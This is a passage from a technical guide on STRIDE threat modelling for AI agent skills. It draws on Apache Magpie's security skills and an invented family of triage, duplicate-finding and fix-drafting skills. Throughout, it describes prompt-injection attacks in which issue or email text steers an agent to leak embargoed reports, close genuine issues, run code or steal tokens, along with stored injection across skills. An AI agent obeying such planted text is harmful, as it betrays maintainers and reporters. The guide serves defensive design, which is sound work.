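One argument against making the steered agent a separate persona (P6) is that it has no goal of its own. "The steered agent leaks a report" is nearly as vague as "a hacker attacks the skill", because it omits who wrote the text, where the agent read it and what the writer wanted. Those details determine how likely the threat is and whether the project could stop it at the source. A separate persona also makes it easy to count the same attack twice, under P1 and again under P6. The May model does not use P6. Its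 entry for an email that asks the import skill to behave as the fixing skill attributes the email to the reporter, and the entry is clear.

The two treatments are compatible if they serve different purposes. The outside persona is used to explain why an attack happens and where it enters, and the steered agent to show how far it could go. When a threat involves both, its entry should list the reporter as the source and the agent as the means. Magpie's STRIDE entries don't yet make this connection, since none of them includes P6, P7 or P8.

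P6 should probably be broader, too. Magpie defines it as an agent that has read external content, but the developers' notes on their command checker say "an injected instruction and an honest mistake are treated identically". A model that misinterprets a legitimate request can propose the same destructive command with no attacker involved. Defining P6 as an agent that proposes a harmful action for any reason would cover both cases.

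### What the adversaries are after

An asset inventory lists what the system protects, which personas want each item and which defences they face. Magpie's inventory covers the security skills. The table below combines three kinds of token that the original lists separately.

| Asset | Sensitivity | Personas | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a tracker entry | Confidential, under embargo | P1, P2, P3 | B2, B3, B4 |
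| Tracker comments | Confidential, under embargo | P2, P3 | B2, B3 |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential until step 16 | P1, P2 | B3, redaction |
| CVE number before the advisory | Under embargo | P2 | B4 |
| Magpie's credentials folder | Secret | P3, P5 | Sandbox |
| Tokens for GitHub, the CVE system and email | Secret, limited in scope | P3 | Sandbox; approval prompts for GitHub |
| Title and body of the public fix | Public, but must not reveal its security purpose | P2 | B3, B4 |
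| Draft advisory | Under embargo until step 13 | P2 | B4 |
| Files outside the project folder | No skill should need them | P3 | Sandbox |

This table has several gaps when checked against the personas. P1 is missing from both credentials rows, although it wants credentials as well as tracker contents. P4 doesn't appear at all, because it wants the agent to act on false information and almost everything in the table is a secret. For the same reason, no asset matches P1's goal of getting a genuine report closed. The table needs entries for things that must stay correct, such as triage decisions, published CVE records and the code itself.

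The October draft partly does this by ranking consequences. It rates credential theft, code execution outside the sandbox and publication of embargoed material as critical, and an unapproved change to a tracker, mailbox or CVE record as high severity. The appendix still contains the old inventory, without P6 to P8.

### Who attacks in practice

On 29 October 2026, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware published *Inside a GitHub Supply Chain Attack Campaign*. They had found a coordinated campaign that targeted public repositories through issues, pull requests and comments. The attackers tried to extract data from build pipelines, and the researchers found evidence of execution.

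The technique was command injection, which needs no language model. Many projects run a script automatically when somebody opens an issue. If the script pastes the issue's title into a shell command (shell interpolation), the shell can treat part of the title as a command, as in SQL injection. A project can prevent this by passing the text through a file, as Magpie requires. Magpie itself has had a flaw of this type, so the scripts beside a skill need the same scrutiny as the skill's instructions.

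The campaign is good evidence that attackers already use the access P1 describes, but not that they can steer an agent. It also suggests a different motive from the one Magpie gives P1, who is interested in one project's security reports. Other campaigns suggest the same. An advisory on Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, describes "hackerbot-claw", an autonomous campaign that scanned public repositories for unsafe workflows and compromised several well-known projects. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* reports that attackers in October even reached repositories that had been inactive for a decade. They seem to have gone through everything the accounts could modify, regardless of its value.

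Openings for attack may be rare. IT-Online's *GitHub Actions workflows house potential security issues* (2026) reports that Kaspersky, another security company, examined 30,000 of GitHub's most popular repositories and found eight with critical flaws that could lead to a supply-chain compromise. But an automated attacker can fail thousands of times and keep trying, so a bulk scan could find a vulnerable project even if it is too obscure for anyone to target deliberately.

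Magpie's eight personas also omit an attacker who has stolen a trusted colleague's account. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 10 November, in which the security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts. The attacker used them to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, and 10,431 of those requests went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach through collaborator or organisation access. In more than 1,800 repositories, the malware ran and sent secrets to the attacker.

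This matters for Magpie because only collaborators on the tracker have the authority to instruct its skills. Some tools also trust stored information only if a collaborator wrote it. P5 is a collaborator with no hostile intent, while P1 is hostile but lacks collaborator access. A few STRIDE entries still seem to use P5 for deliberate acts, such as an insider closing a report and later disputing who did it. Adding a ninth persona, the hijacked collaborator, would be clearer.

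### The attackers Magpie leaves out

If someone reports a flaw in Magpie that only an attacker excluded from the threat model could exploit, the developers can close the report as out of scope.

Excluding **a malicious operator** is reasonable because she can already read the tracker, and no control on the agent would stop her from copying an embargoed report and publishing it. But the exclusion should cover only the person running the agent. A hostile colleague, or a thief with a colleague's account, doesn't control the operator's machine, so the skills can still defend against either.

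**Code already running as the user** has much the same power, since it can open her files and use her logins without the agent. Excluding it is fair, but the boundary is awkward because P3 also runs code on her machine. Magpie separates the two by how the code arrived. If a package loaded by one of its tools escapes a containment measure the project claims to provide, a report of the escape is valid. Malware that arrived by another route is out of scope.

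The operator's code editor may provide that other route. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a stealer triggered by VS Code, a popular editor. If the operator's editor ran it under her account, Magpie's defences against P7 wouldn't help, even though the attack had come from a hostile repository. Excluding an attacker from the threat model doesn't indicate how common such attacks are.

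Magpie excludes **a malicious model provider** from its threat model, which matters more for private content than for harmful commands. The provider receives whatever the harness sends, so a project that doesn't trust it can only withhold private content or run a model itself. Magpie has to trust whichever models a project approves for private content. The controls that limit P6 apply to a harmful command whether a bug report or the provider caused it, so the exclusion gives up less protection than it seems to. Magpie also excludes a malicious harness, and that exclusion is harder to avoid because the harness enforces the sandbox.

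The developers also exclude anyone who can break the encryption on web traffic. That is sensible for a volunteer project, but it is why P4 can do so little.

### Personas for the invented family

The three invented skills need six personas.

| Persona | What it can do | What it can't do | Goal | Where it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporter | Write public issues from any account and read the summaries | Apply labels, approve actions or read the private tracker | Obtain credentials or embargoed reports; get a genuine issue closed | Issue text, which all three skills read |
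| Embargo watcher | Read everything public | Read the private tracker | Learn of a vulnerability before the advisory | Summaries and pull requests |
| Hijacked collaborator | Do whatever a colleague's account permits, including changing code | Answer the operator's approval prompts | Steal credentials or plant code | Tests, settings files and comments |
| Compromised package | Run code when draft-fix runs the tests | Reach files or hosts that the harness blocks | Steal credentials | The test run |
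| Hurried operator | Approve anything, change settings and read both trackers | Take back what people have already read | Clear the queue | Approval prompts and local settings |
| Steered agent | Attempt anything the login and harness allow | Approve its own proposals | Whatever the injected text asks for | Tool calls |

The outside reporter covers both the bulk attacker and the person with a grudge against this project, because they have the same access. The operator should test for both goals, since a defence that protects her credentials won't necessarily stop a wrongful closure.

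The table omits three of Magpie's personas for now. The operator wrote the skills herself, so the distribution source is not a threat until she installs someone else's skills. She opens only her own project in the harness, so the hostile repository doesn't apply either, but it would if she used draft-fix on a contributor's fork. The network attacker can be left out as long as all the skills' traffic goes to GitHub over encrypted connections.

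Each limit in the third column depends on a setting. Only the tracker's members-only rule for labels stops the outside reporter from applying them, and only the harness's confirmation prompt stops the steered agent from approving its own proposals. The operator should check these settings on the real accounts and machine before relying on the limits.

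## How is a STRIDE row written for a skill?

A STRIDE row describes one threat precisely enough for a reviewer to check whether the attack is possible and whether the defences would stop it. Each row in Apache Magpie's tables has six cells. Row A.2, for example, covers an email written to get private discussion included in the reply.

| Cell | Row A.2 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A.2: the second row for family A, the skills that import reports |
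| Category | Information disclosure |
| Adversary | P1, the malicious reporter |
| Boundary | B1→B3: the request arrives as outside text, and private material would leave the tracker |
| Threat | An email asks for an acknowledgement that includes the earlier discussion, so that the agent replies with tracker contents |
| Mitigation | M.3: replies to reporters use only approved templates. M.4: a person writes the acknowledgement |

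The identifier combines the family's letter with a number and leaves out the category, so the developers can move a row from tampering to disclosure without breaking references to it. The arrow in the boundary cell runs from where the attack enters to where it does harm. Both of A.2's mitigations act on the outgoing reply, so they could still work even if nobody noticed the planted request arriving.

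The M numbers refer to a separate list of 36 controls, which gives the file or human process behind each one. Numbering them shows which rows depend on the same control. Three of the five repudiation rows rely on M.9, which records the agent's actions under a bot account, so protection is weaker in all three if a project never sets up that account. The numbers need checking, because row A.6, about a reporter who denies having sent a report, cites M.9 for archiving the email's headers, but the list doesn't mention headers under M.9. A later section covers which controls software enforces.

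Other organisations record more. AWS gives each threat a severity, prerequisites, an impact and a list of affected assets. According to GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, its teams should open an issue for each threat, with an assignee and a due date. Magpie keeps some of this information elsewhere. Its personas cover many prerequisites, and the October draft rates the severity of breaking each claimed property. But few of those properties refer to a STRIDE row, so a reader can't easily tell how serious A.2 is. A severity column would be worth adding.

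Magpie's rows contain no estimate of likelihood either, and any figure would be hard to defend. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which injected text succeeded about one time in four against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is long out of date, and injection studies differ in their agents, attacks and definitions of success.

### The six categories, applied to a skill

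The table in *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) matches the STRIDE categories to the parts of a system diagram. Data in transit mainly faces tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while a running process can face all six threats. A skill in use is a process, so its author should ask about all six.

Spoofing means impersonating someone or something. GitHub checks who can log in to an account, but it doesn't check a claim in an issue that the text comes from a maintainer, and a model may repeat that claim as fact in its summary. In Apache Magpie's row A.5, a reporter forges an email's sender address to look like a known committer (someone with write access to the code). The skill is supposed to classify the report by its content and ignore the claimed identity, and a person confirms who deserves the credit.

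*STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) defines tampering as modifying data or code and gives the example of changing a file on a disk, which requires some access to the disk. But a reporter can tamper with a skill's output without access to the tracker, by influencing the agent's decision before the agent records it. In row A.1, the clearest example, text in an email changes how the import skill classifies the report.

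Shostack calls repudiation "an awful name" and treats it as a question of whether software keeps the right logs. Row B.6 describes an insider who closes a tracker entry as invalid and later disputes whether he or the agent did it. Magpie uses the bot account to separate the agent's actions from a person's. With a skill, the agent may also have closed the entry because of something a stranger wrote. To establish that, the log needs a copy of the text the agent read, since the stranger may have edited the original before anyone checks.

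Row D.1 covers information disclosure through as little as one word, such as "vulnerability" in the title or description of a public pull request while the report is under embargo. The adversary is P2, the hostile public contributor. Magpie's fixing skill removes such words until the advisory is out.

For denial of service, row A.7 describes a reporter who floods the security list with thousands of bogus messages to use up the agent's import budget or its quota of GitHub requests. Magpie has no defence of its own and leaves the problem to the list's moderators. The row could also mention the operator's attention, since she can lose patience long before the agent's budget is used up, and her approval is the last check on what the skills publish.

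Elevation of privilege means gaining an ability that nobody authorised. In row A.4, a reporter sends an email telling the import skill to act as the fixing skill and apply a patch to the public code. He could already write an email, and if the attack works he can also propose code through the operator's login. The threat exists because a skill is only text, so an agent that drifts from one skill's role into another's keeps whatever tools and credentials the harness has given it.

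### Where prompt injection belongs

Eight of Apache Magpie's 33 rows describe text that someone planted to steer an agent. The developers classify these rows by effect, so four are tampering, three are elevation of privilege and one is information disclosure.

Naming each row by its effect is useful mainly because the effect suggests a defence. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) gives this as the purpose of the categories, because each has its own set of possible mitigations. If injected text might change a label, the skill can work out the label from facts the text's author doesn't control, such as whether a fix has been merged. If the text might get the skill to reveal a secret, a token with fewer permissions helps. A single row called "prompt injection" would probably lead to only one defence, a filter on incoming text, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that existing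 defences reduce the risk of injection but don't eliminate it.

The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly separates the route injected text takes from the attacker's goal. It distinguishes three routes: the user's own message, an outside resource, and training or retrieval data. An issue is an outside resource regardless of its author's goal.

*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion. There is a reasonable case for this, since none of the six original category names suggests injection, and a reviewer who learned STRIDE on ordinary software might never ask about it. But the new category mixes causes with results. An injected instruction that leads to an unsafe tool call would count as both prompt injection and unsafe tool invocation, and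 usually as elevation of privilege or information disclosure as well. A reviewer can get the same reminder by asking, under each of the six categories, what the text a skill reads could make the skill do.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies untrusted text that reaches a prompt as tampering, whatever it goes on to cause. Its rules were written to find flaws in OpenClaw's source code. Untrusted data that steers a tool has a separate tampering category, because different code handles it and a check in one place doesn't protect the other. This works well for an auditor who needs to know which component to fix. Someone writing a skill usually can't change how the harness builds its prompts, so classifying threats by their effect is more useful to her.

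*STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines tampering as poisoning training data or the model itself, which permanently changes the model's behaviour. Row A.1 wouldn't fit that definition, since the email doesn't change the model. The definition is more relevant to people who train models than to people who write skills for them.

Filing by effect is still sometimes awkward, because one attack can have several effects in sequence. Shostack keeps his lists manageable by recording only first-order threats. For example, he leaves out all the tampering that becomes possible once an attacker has administrator rights. For a skill, a workable version of this rule is to file each threat under the first harm to something the project protects. By that rule, two of Magpie's elevation rows look misplaced. Row C.3, where a malicious package steals a token, would be disclosure, and row D.4, where injected text leads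 to a pull request that weakens a security check, would be tampering.

AWS avoids choosing a single category by letting one threat carry several. That works for a database, but separate rows are easier to review if the effects need different defences. The choice doesn't merit much time, since Microsoft itself described STRIDE as "not a rigorous classification mechanism".

### What Magpie's tables contain

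The November 2026 version of Apache Magpie's appendix has these rows:

| Family | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: importing reports | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| B: triage and reconciliation | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C: CVE allocation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D: public fixes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
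| E: closure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F: writing security models | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 33 |

Disclosure is the largest category, as expected for skills that handle embargoed reports. The totals are not very informative beyond that, because reclassifying C.3 and D.4 as suggested above would change them to 13 disclosure, 10 tampering and 3 elevation without changing any of the threats.

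Of the 36 combinations of family and category, 12 have no row, and the document doesn't explain any of these gaps individually. A general exclusion partly explains the gaps in the denial-of-service column, because Magpie considers GitHub, mail archives and CVE services responsible for handling attacks on their own availability. But the exclusion doesn't cover attacks that crash Magpie's own tools. The project has had a bug that allowed this outside the security family, when a malformed marker in text controlled by an outside author crashed a statistics dashboard.

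Nothing explains the missing spoofing rows. Some tools must trust only information a collaborator wrote, presumably because an outsider could otherwise imitate the format and feed them false data. That would be spoofing, and family B seems a natural place for a row about it. The missing repudiation row in family E may also be an oversight, since closure includes publishing the CVE record and a release manager might later deny approving publication.

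It's also possible that the developers considered all 12 combinations and were right to leave them empty. A reader can't tell, because an empty cell looks the same whether the developers found nothing, ruled the threat out of scope, or never looked. Recording "considered, none found", with a reason, removes the ambiguity.

It also makes the author look for threats she might otherwise miss. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack admits that he misses threats when he works without a structure, and leans towards attacks he has seen recently or enjoys solving. In the same way, an author who has just read about GitLost will think of leaks long before logs.

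Zhang and colleagues give a reason for each category they exclude, so a reader who disagrees knows which reason to dispute. They leave out general denial of service because reading source code can't reveal how a program behaves under load, though they keep flaws visible in the code, such as a missing size check. They leave out repudiation because it concerns audit logs, which they weren't studying. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to audit false positives* similarly advises marking the threat "Not Applicable" and writing a justification that cites a document and section.

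The objection to all this is the paperwork. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* concedes that even a tiny diagram produces at least 18 threats, many or most of which don't matter. It sees the value of the exercise in working out which do. GitLab's staff use the six categories as prompts and concentrate on likely or damaging threats, because a long list of obscure ones would be distracting. One-line notes seem a fair compromise, and Magpie would need only twelve.

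In the invented family, the operator might write this note for find-duplicates: "Spoofing: considered, none found. The skill compares the text of issues and does not use the filer's identity." A colleague could object that the skill also reads triage-issue's earlier summaries. A stranger might post a comment laid out like one of those summaries, and find-duplicates would need a way to tell the two apart. Because the note gave a reason, which an empty cell would not have done, the colleague could see why it was wrong and replace it with a row.

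### One set of rows per skill, or per family?

Apache Magpie's developers write rows for a whole family of skills and note inside a row where one skill differs. The appendix lists 14 security skills, so writing a separate set for each would mean considering 84 combinations, compared with 36 in the family tables. Doing so for all 85 skills in Magpie would mean 510. Skills in a family also share inputs and controls, so many of the separate rows would be copies, and sooner or later somebody would update one copy and forget the others.

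A family's full table can hide the fact that one of its skills has no recorded threats of its own. Family B's rows mention three of its four skills, the ones that synchronise, deduplicate and invalidate reports, but not `security-issue-triage`. Row B.1, about a comment that flips a report between valid and invalid, does not fully cover that skill. One of the row's mitigations applies only to the synchronising skill, which works out labels from events such as a merged fix. A skill that assesses a new report has no such event to rely on.

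Family A has a milder version of the problem. Most of its rows concern email, but one of its five skills imports scanner results and another imports public pull requests. The threat of a forged sender address barely applies to a scanner file, where the equivalent threat is a file that didn't come from the scanner.

The STRIDE table in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is coarser still, with one row per category for the entire toolkit and no adversary or trust boundary. The disclosure row describes an agent that leaks secrets, personal data or internal context through tools or messages. That description is too general to write a test from, though it may be enough to explain what the toolkit is for.

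Two skills can share rows if the boundary exercise gave them the same lists of reads, writes and credentials. A skill with an extra input, output or credential needs its own row for whatever that addition makes possible. Each shared row should name the skills it covers, so that an omission like the one in family B is easy to spot. The invented family has only three skills and 18 combinations, so the operator can consider each skill separately.

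### Family F, where private input becomes a public document

Family F consists of the three skills that Apache Magpie's developers added in September. They turn the private tracker's history into a public security model, a set of general statements about what the project does and doesn't treat as a vulnerability. In the other families, private material is supposed to stay private until the advisory, whereas these skills are meant to publish something derived from it.

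A leak can therefore come from combining reports, even if the skill copies none of them. Suppose a project has closed four reports of a parser crashing on very large files, judging each crash harmless. A skill could reasonably summarise them as a known non-finding, an entry that reviewers use to close similar reports. But if a fifth report is still under embargo because its crash does allow an attack, an entry worded to distinguish the harmless crashes from the dangerous one would reveal it. Row F.1 covers this threat. The updating skill has to remove confidential details before it displays a proposed entry, and postpone any entry that it can't write without describing a live vulnerability. Removing the details before display presumably also prevents a hurried operator from approving a confidential draft.

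The other two disclosure rows concern smaller details. In F.2, the document reveals a reporter's identity or the team's private debate, and in F.7, a pull request names the scanning programme or company that prompted it. The name could be in a commit message or a branch name, where a reviewer reading only the document wouldn't see it.

Repudiation also takes an unusual form in F.6, where people later dispute whether a maintainer agreed to a statement or the agent inferred it. The skills label each significant statement with its origin, and nobody may close a vulnerability report based on an inferred statement. A later section covers F.3 and F.4, two tampering rows about attempts to corrupt the security model itself.

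### Rows for the invented skills

The operator's six rows for triage-issue follow Magpie's format. Where a stranger's text works through the agent, the adversary cell names both.

| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-1 | Spoofing | Outside reporter | Input | An issue claims to come from a maintainer, and the public summary repeats the claim as fact | A script takes the author's role from GitHub's account records and adds it to the summary |
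| TI-2 | Tampering | Outside reporter, through the steered agent | Input | Text in one issue changes the labels that the skill proposes for other people's issues | The harness starts a fresh session for each issue |
| TI-3 | Repudiation | Hurried operator | Output | A genuine issue gets the label "invalid", and nobody can establish whether the operator or the skill chose it | The skill posts from its own bot account; the harness saves the issue text, the proposal and the approval |
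| TI-4 | Disclosure | Outside reporter, through the steered agent | Input → private tracker → output | Text in an issue makes the skill read an embargoed report and put details in a public summary | The skill's token reaches only the public tracker |
| TI-5 | Denial of service | Outside reporter | Input | Hundreds of issues use up the model budget and fill the approval queue | A script limits how many issues enter each run, in total and per account |
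| TI-6 | Elevation | Outside reporter, through the steered agent | Input → output | Text in an issue makes the skill close issues or change the repository with the operator's login | The harness allows two write operations, a comment and a label, and only on the issue under triage |

TI-1 protects against a false claim in the text, but not against the hijacked collaborator, whose account really has the role GitHub reports. The operator should note that limit in the row, or someone may assume TI-1 covers every kind of impersonation.

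Without the mitigation in TI-2, text in the fourth issue of a session could influence the labels on every later issue. Starting a new session for each issue adds a little overhead but keeps that text away from the later ones. The text can still affect the fourth issue's own labels, but a reporter could do that anyway by lying about the bug.

The mitigation in TI-3 saves the issue text because GitHub's log of who applied the label wouldn't show what the skill had read. Unless the skill had a separate bot account, the log would show only the operator's name, whether she chose the label herself or approved it in a batch of fifty.

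Once the operator has narrowed the token, there is no obvious way left to carry out TI-4. The row should stay, because somebody may later want to widen the token so that the skill can check for related security reports, and they can see from the row what the narrow token was preventing. A second disclosure row would also make sense, because users sometimes report a vulnerability on the public tracker by mistake, and a clear summary with a "security" label would help the embargo watcher find it. The watcher could do this without injecting text or having access to anything private.

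The limits in TI-5 protect the budget and the operator's attention, but they protect honest reporters less. Someone with a hundred accounts could still fill every run and keep genuine issues waiting. TI-6 may depend on the same injected text as TI-4, but it needs a different defence because a token that can label public issues may also be able to close them.

Draft-fix needs an elevation row of its own, because it runs code.

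| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-1 | Elevation | Outside reporter, through the steered agent | Input → operator's machine | The skill copies code from an issue into a test, and the test run executes it with the operator's privileges | Tests run in a container with no network access and no credentials |

The harm is that a person who could only write an issue can now run code on the operator's laptop. The skill's edit to a file isn't tampering, because adding a test is part of its job. The operator's approval of the pull request doesn't help, because the tests have already run by the time she sees it. Apache Magpie has a similar rule for code that arrives with a security report. The code never runs directly on the maintainer's machine, only in an isolated container after the operator agrees.

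### Repairing a bad row

Suppose the operator's first attempt at a row for find-duplicates looks like this:

| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-1 | Tampering, disclosure | Hacker | GitHub | Prompt injection | Sanitise input |

Every cell in this row is filled in, but there is nothing to test. AWS uses a sentence pattern that helps with rows like this by requiring the writer to state who the attacker is, what they need beforehand, what they can do, what happens as a result, and which assets are harmed.

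The operator starts with the worst result the skill could cause. For find-duplicates, working with ordinary public issues, that is getting a genuine report closed, so the asset is the tracker's accuracy and the category is tampering. A leak would be a different result with a different defence, so it goes in another row. The attacker is an outside reporter, who needs only an account and an issue that the skill will read. The operator can then write the threat as one sentence: "An outside reporter with an ordinary account can write an issue that makes find-duplicates propose closing someone else's report, so that a real bug disappears from the queue."

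With the threat stated this specifically, "sanitise input" looks like a weak defence, since the harmful issue might read like any other bug report. A more specific defence is a script that refuses any proposal to close the older of two matching issues, because find-duplicates normally closes the newer one. A reporter then can't remove an existing issue by filing a new one, although he could still file a decoy and wait for a genuine report to arrive after it. For that case, the approval prompt should show the operator the full text of both issues.

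| ID | Category | Adversary | Boundary | Threat | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD-1 | Tampering | Outside reporter, through the steered agent | Input → output | An issue makes the skill propose closing someone else's genuine report as a duplicate | A script refuses to close the older of two issues; the approval prompt shows both in full |

The operator can now test the script by replacing the model with a stand-in that proposes closing the older issue. The prompt is harder to test because the result depends on whether she reads both issues before approving.

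## What goes wrong when one skill reads what another has written?

A cross-skill threat arises only from a combination of skills. STRIDE rows written one skill at a time tend to miss such threats, because each row covers an attack only as far as that skill's output.

Triage-issue's six rows, for example, cover strangers who want a false label, a leaked report or an exhausted budget. They don't cover a dull, plausible summary that does no harm in public but misleads the next skill to read it. When the operator moves on to find-duplicates, those summaries look like tidy input from her own software, so she may not ask who supplied the facts in them. Her tests could also miss the problem, because she would probably test each skill in one sitting and the harm might appear a week later in a different skill.

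### Magpie's four cross-skill threats

The May model in Apache Magpie lists four cross-skill threats, X1 to X4, and describes them as arising from the combination of skills. That description fits X1 and X2 but not X3 or X4.

X1 is a stored injection, in which hostile text stays in a data store until a skill reads it. On day 0, a malicious reporter sends a crafted email. The import skill fails to recognise part of the email as an injection and copies that part into a new entry in the private tracker. On day 7, a triager runs `security-issue-sync`, which reads the entry, including the planted text.

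The text can do more damage once the synchronising skill reads it, because that skill can propose label changes and public cross-references, which the import skill has no reason to do. The text also looks more trustworthy because it is now in a private tracker entry that the agent wrote. Starting a fresh session for each report wouldn't help, since the synchronising skill fetches the text from the tracker again.

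Whoever writes row B.1, which covers injected text in a tracker comment, has to know that strangers' words end up in the tracker. They can learn that only by looking at what the import skills write, which is a reason to keep X1 even though it arguably adds nothing to B.1. Because strangers' words reach the tracker this way, Magpie's developers intend each skill to apply the redaction and marking controls again whenever it reads the tracker. A later section covers how effective those controls are.

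In X2, a hostile contributor combines a private tracker address with a public code change, each harmless on its own. The synchronising skill could publish the address when it posts cross-references, and the fixing skill could publish the code change when it writes the pull request. The attack involves no injection, and neither skill has to read the other's output, since the contributor makes the connection himself.

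Magpie's rules against this contradict each other. M.12 lets a pull request link to the tracker entry once the advisory is out, while M.13 forbids public pull requests from ever referring to tracker entries. Either rule would protect the embargo, but someone writing a new skill wouldn't know which to follow.

The invented family could make the same mistake. Suppose find-duplicates uses its broad login to match a public crash report with an embargoed one, and the operator approves closing the public report as a duplicate without linking to the original. The next day, draft-fix opens a pull request for the same part of the parser. The embargo watcher can reasonably guess that the original report was missing from the public tracker because it was embargoed.

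In X3, someone leaves the credentials folder open after debugging. This can happen with one skill and one forgotten setting, so combining skills isn't the cause. A larger family of skills makes the mistake more dangerous only because more runs can happen before anyone notices.

*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes a related problem with permissions that nobody has changed. When a user of Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI approves a folder, the approval covers all later changes to its files, whoever makes them. Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three closed the report as not a bug. There is a case for their decision, because a person who trusts a shared folder already trusts the people who can edit it, and she would learn to approve frequent prompts without reading them. But colleagues may join, leave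 or lose control of their accounts after she approves the folder, so the permission, as in the previous case, outlasts the circumstances that justified it.

X4 is a compromised package that reads the agent's GitHub token and sends it to GitHub's API, which the sandbox has to allow. This attack also needs only one skill. Magpie's developers consider the remaining risk bounded because the token should be able to write to only one public repository. That limits what a thief can do with the token, but the package could still send data out through its own GitHub login, because the sandbox checks the host rather than the account.

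A project can deal with X3 and X4 once for all its skills, in the harness settings and token scopes, and record them as family-wide rows. It has to review X1 and X2 again whenever somebody adds a skill, because a new reader or a new public output can supply the missing step in an attack.

### When the stored text becomes a rule

Two of Magpie's rows for the skills that write public security models, F.3 and F.4, resemble X1 but could do more lasting damage. In F.3, a reporter whose finding the team rejected plants a comment claiming that the team considers this kind of behaviour intentional. If the updating skill treats the comment as true, it may propose a new known non-finding for the security model. People check known non-findings first when deciding how to handle a report, so a false one could lead them to close a whole class of genuine reports without checking the rest of the model. In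 F.4, a wider claim, such as one that marks an untrusted input as trusted, does the same kind of damage.

The developers' main defence is to apply the proposed model to every report the project has fixed. If the new wording would have closed one of those reports, the skill is not allowed to publish it. This seems a good check because it depends on the effect of the change, not on spotting the planted comment. It can't help with types of vulnerability that the project has never fixed. For those, Magpie relies on a rule that each new entry must cite a claim already in the model. Magpie's own list of known non-findings is still empty, so nobody has yet had a chance to corrupt it.

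### Drawing the graph

The lists of reads and writes that located the trust boundaries can also show how text moves between skills. The method needs only a sheet of paper:

1. Draw a node for each skill and each data store. A store is anything that keeps data between runs, including issue comments, labels, settings files, the project folder and any memory the harness saves.
2. Draw an arrow from each store to the skills that read it, and from each skill to the stores it writes. Use a dashed arrow where the instructions don't call for a read or write but the login and harness would allow it.
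3. Mark every store that an outsider can write to.
4. Mark each skill that reads a marked store, then each store that a marked skill writes. Repeat until no new marks appear.
5. List every path that runs from an outsider's text to a privileged egress.

In symbols, let M₀ be the set of stores that outsiders can write to directly. Each round of step 4 adds the stores that one more skill can contaminate:

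Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ ∪ {d : some skill reads a store in Mₖ and writes to d}

The set of marked stores never shrinks, so with n stores the marks stop spreading after at most n rounds. This is a manual version of the tracking behind GitHub's integrity filter.

The list in Step 5 should also include paths that end in code execution. Listing only paths to privileged egress would omit row DF-1, where the harm happens on the operator's own laptop.

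The hardest decision is when to remove a mark. A summary should keep it, however harmless the wording looks, because the model that wrote the summary had read the hostile text. A script that reduces the text to one of twelve permitted labels removes the stranger's words, but the stranger may still have influenced which label the skill chose. That matters if the label "ready to fix" causes draft-fix to start work. It helps to use one mark for text that might contain instructions and a lighter one for choices that might be wrong.

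The operator's approval shouldn't automatically remove either mark. She approves a summary for publication, which is a much lower standard than approving it for another skill to rely on. A reviewed pull request is a more reasonable point at which to remove the marks, though the decision then depends on the quality of the review.

Fifteen skills give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, or 182 counting only the fourteen that Magpie's appendix names. Order matters because the import skill can affect the synchronising skill without being affected by it. A pair needs examining for stored injection only if one skill writes to a store that the other reads. There are also fifteen easily forgotten cases in which a skill reads what it wrote in an earlier run.

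For Magpie, this rule may eliminate fewer pairs than expected, because most of the security skills use the same private tracker. Dividing the tracker into fields would help. For instance, if the import skills never read CVE numbers, the skill that records those numbers can't affect the import skills through them.

Another shortcut is to examine each store instead of each pair. Five Magpie skills import reports and four triage or reconcile them, which makes 20 pairs connected by the text of tracker entries. A reviewer can cover all 20 by asking what the worst text is that any importer could store, and what the most harmful thing is that any reader could do with it. Longer chains don't need to be counted separately, because step 4 carries the marks through them.

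The graph won't find X2, where an observer combines what the skills publish. To find it, the author can list everything the skills would publish about each secret before the advisory, then read the whole list as an outsider would.

### The invented family's paths

In the invented family, a stranger can write directly only to public issues. The marks spread from there to all three skills, and then to summaries, labels, proposed closures, edited files and pull requests. The graph also adds an input that the original lists left out, triage-issue's summary. The lists gave draft-fix's only input as "a public issue", but a tool that fetches an issue usually fetches its comments too, and the summary is one of them.

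With only the solid arrows, these are the main paths:

| Path from the public issue | What the outside reporter could achieve | Existing row |
|---|---|---|
| Triage-issue → summary or label | A false statement or label on the tracker | TI-1, TI-2 |
| Find-duplicates → closure | A genuine report closed | FD-1 |
| Draft-fix → test run | Code runs on the operator's machine | DF-1 |
| Draft-fix → pull request | A harmful change reaches a reviewer | None |
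| Triage-issue → summary → find-duplicates → closure | A genuine report closed on the strength of the project's own summary | None |
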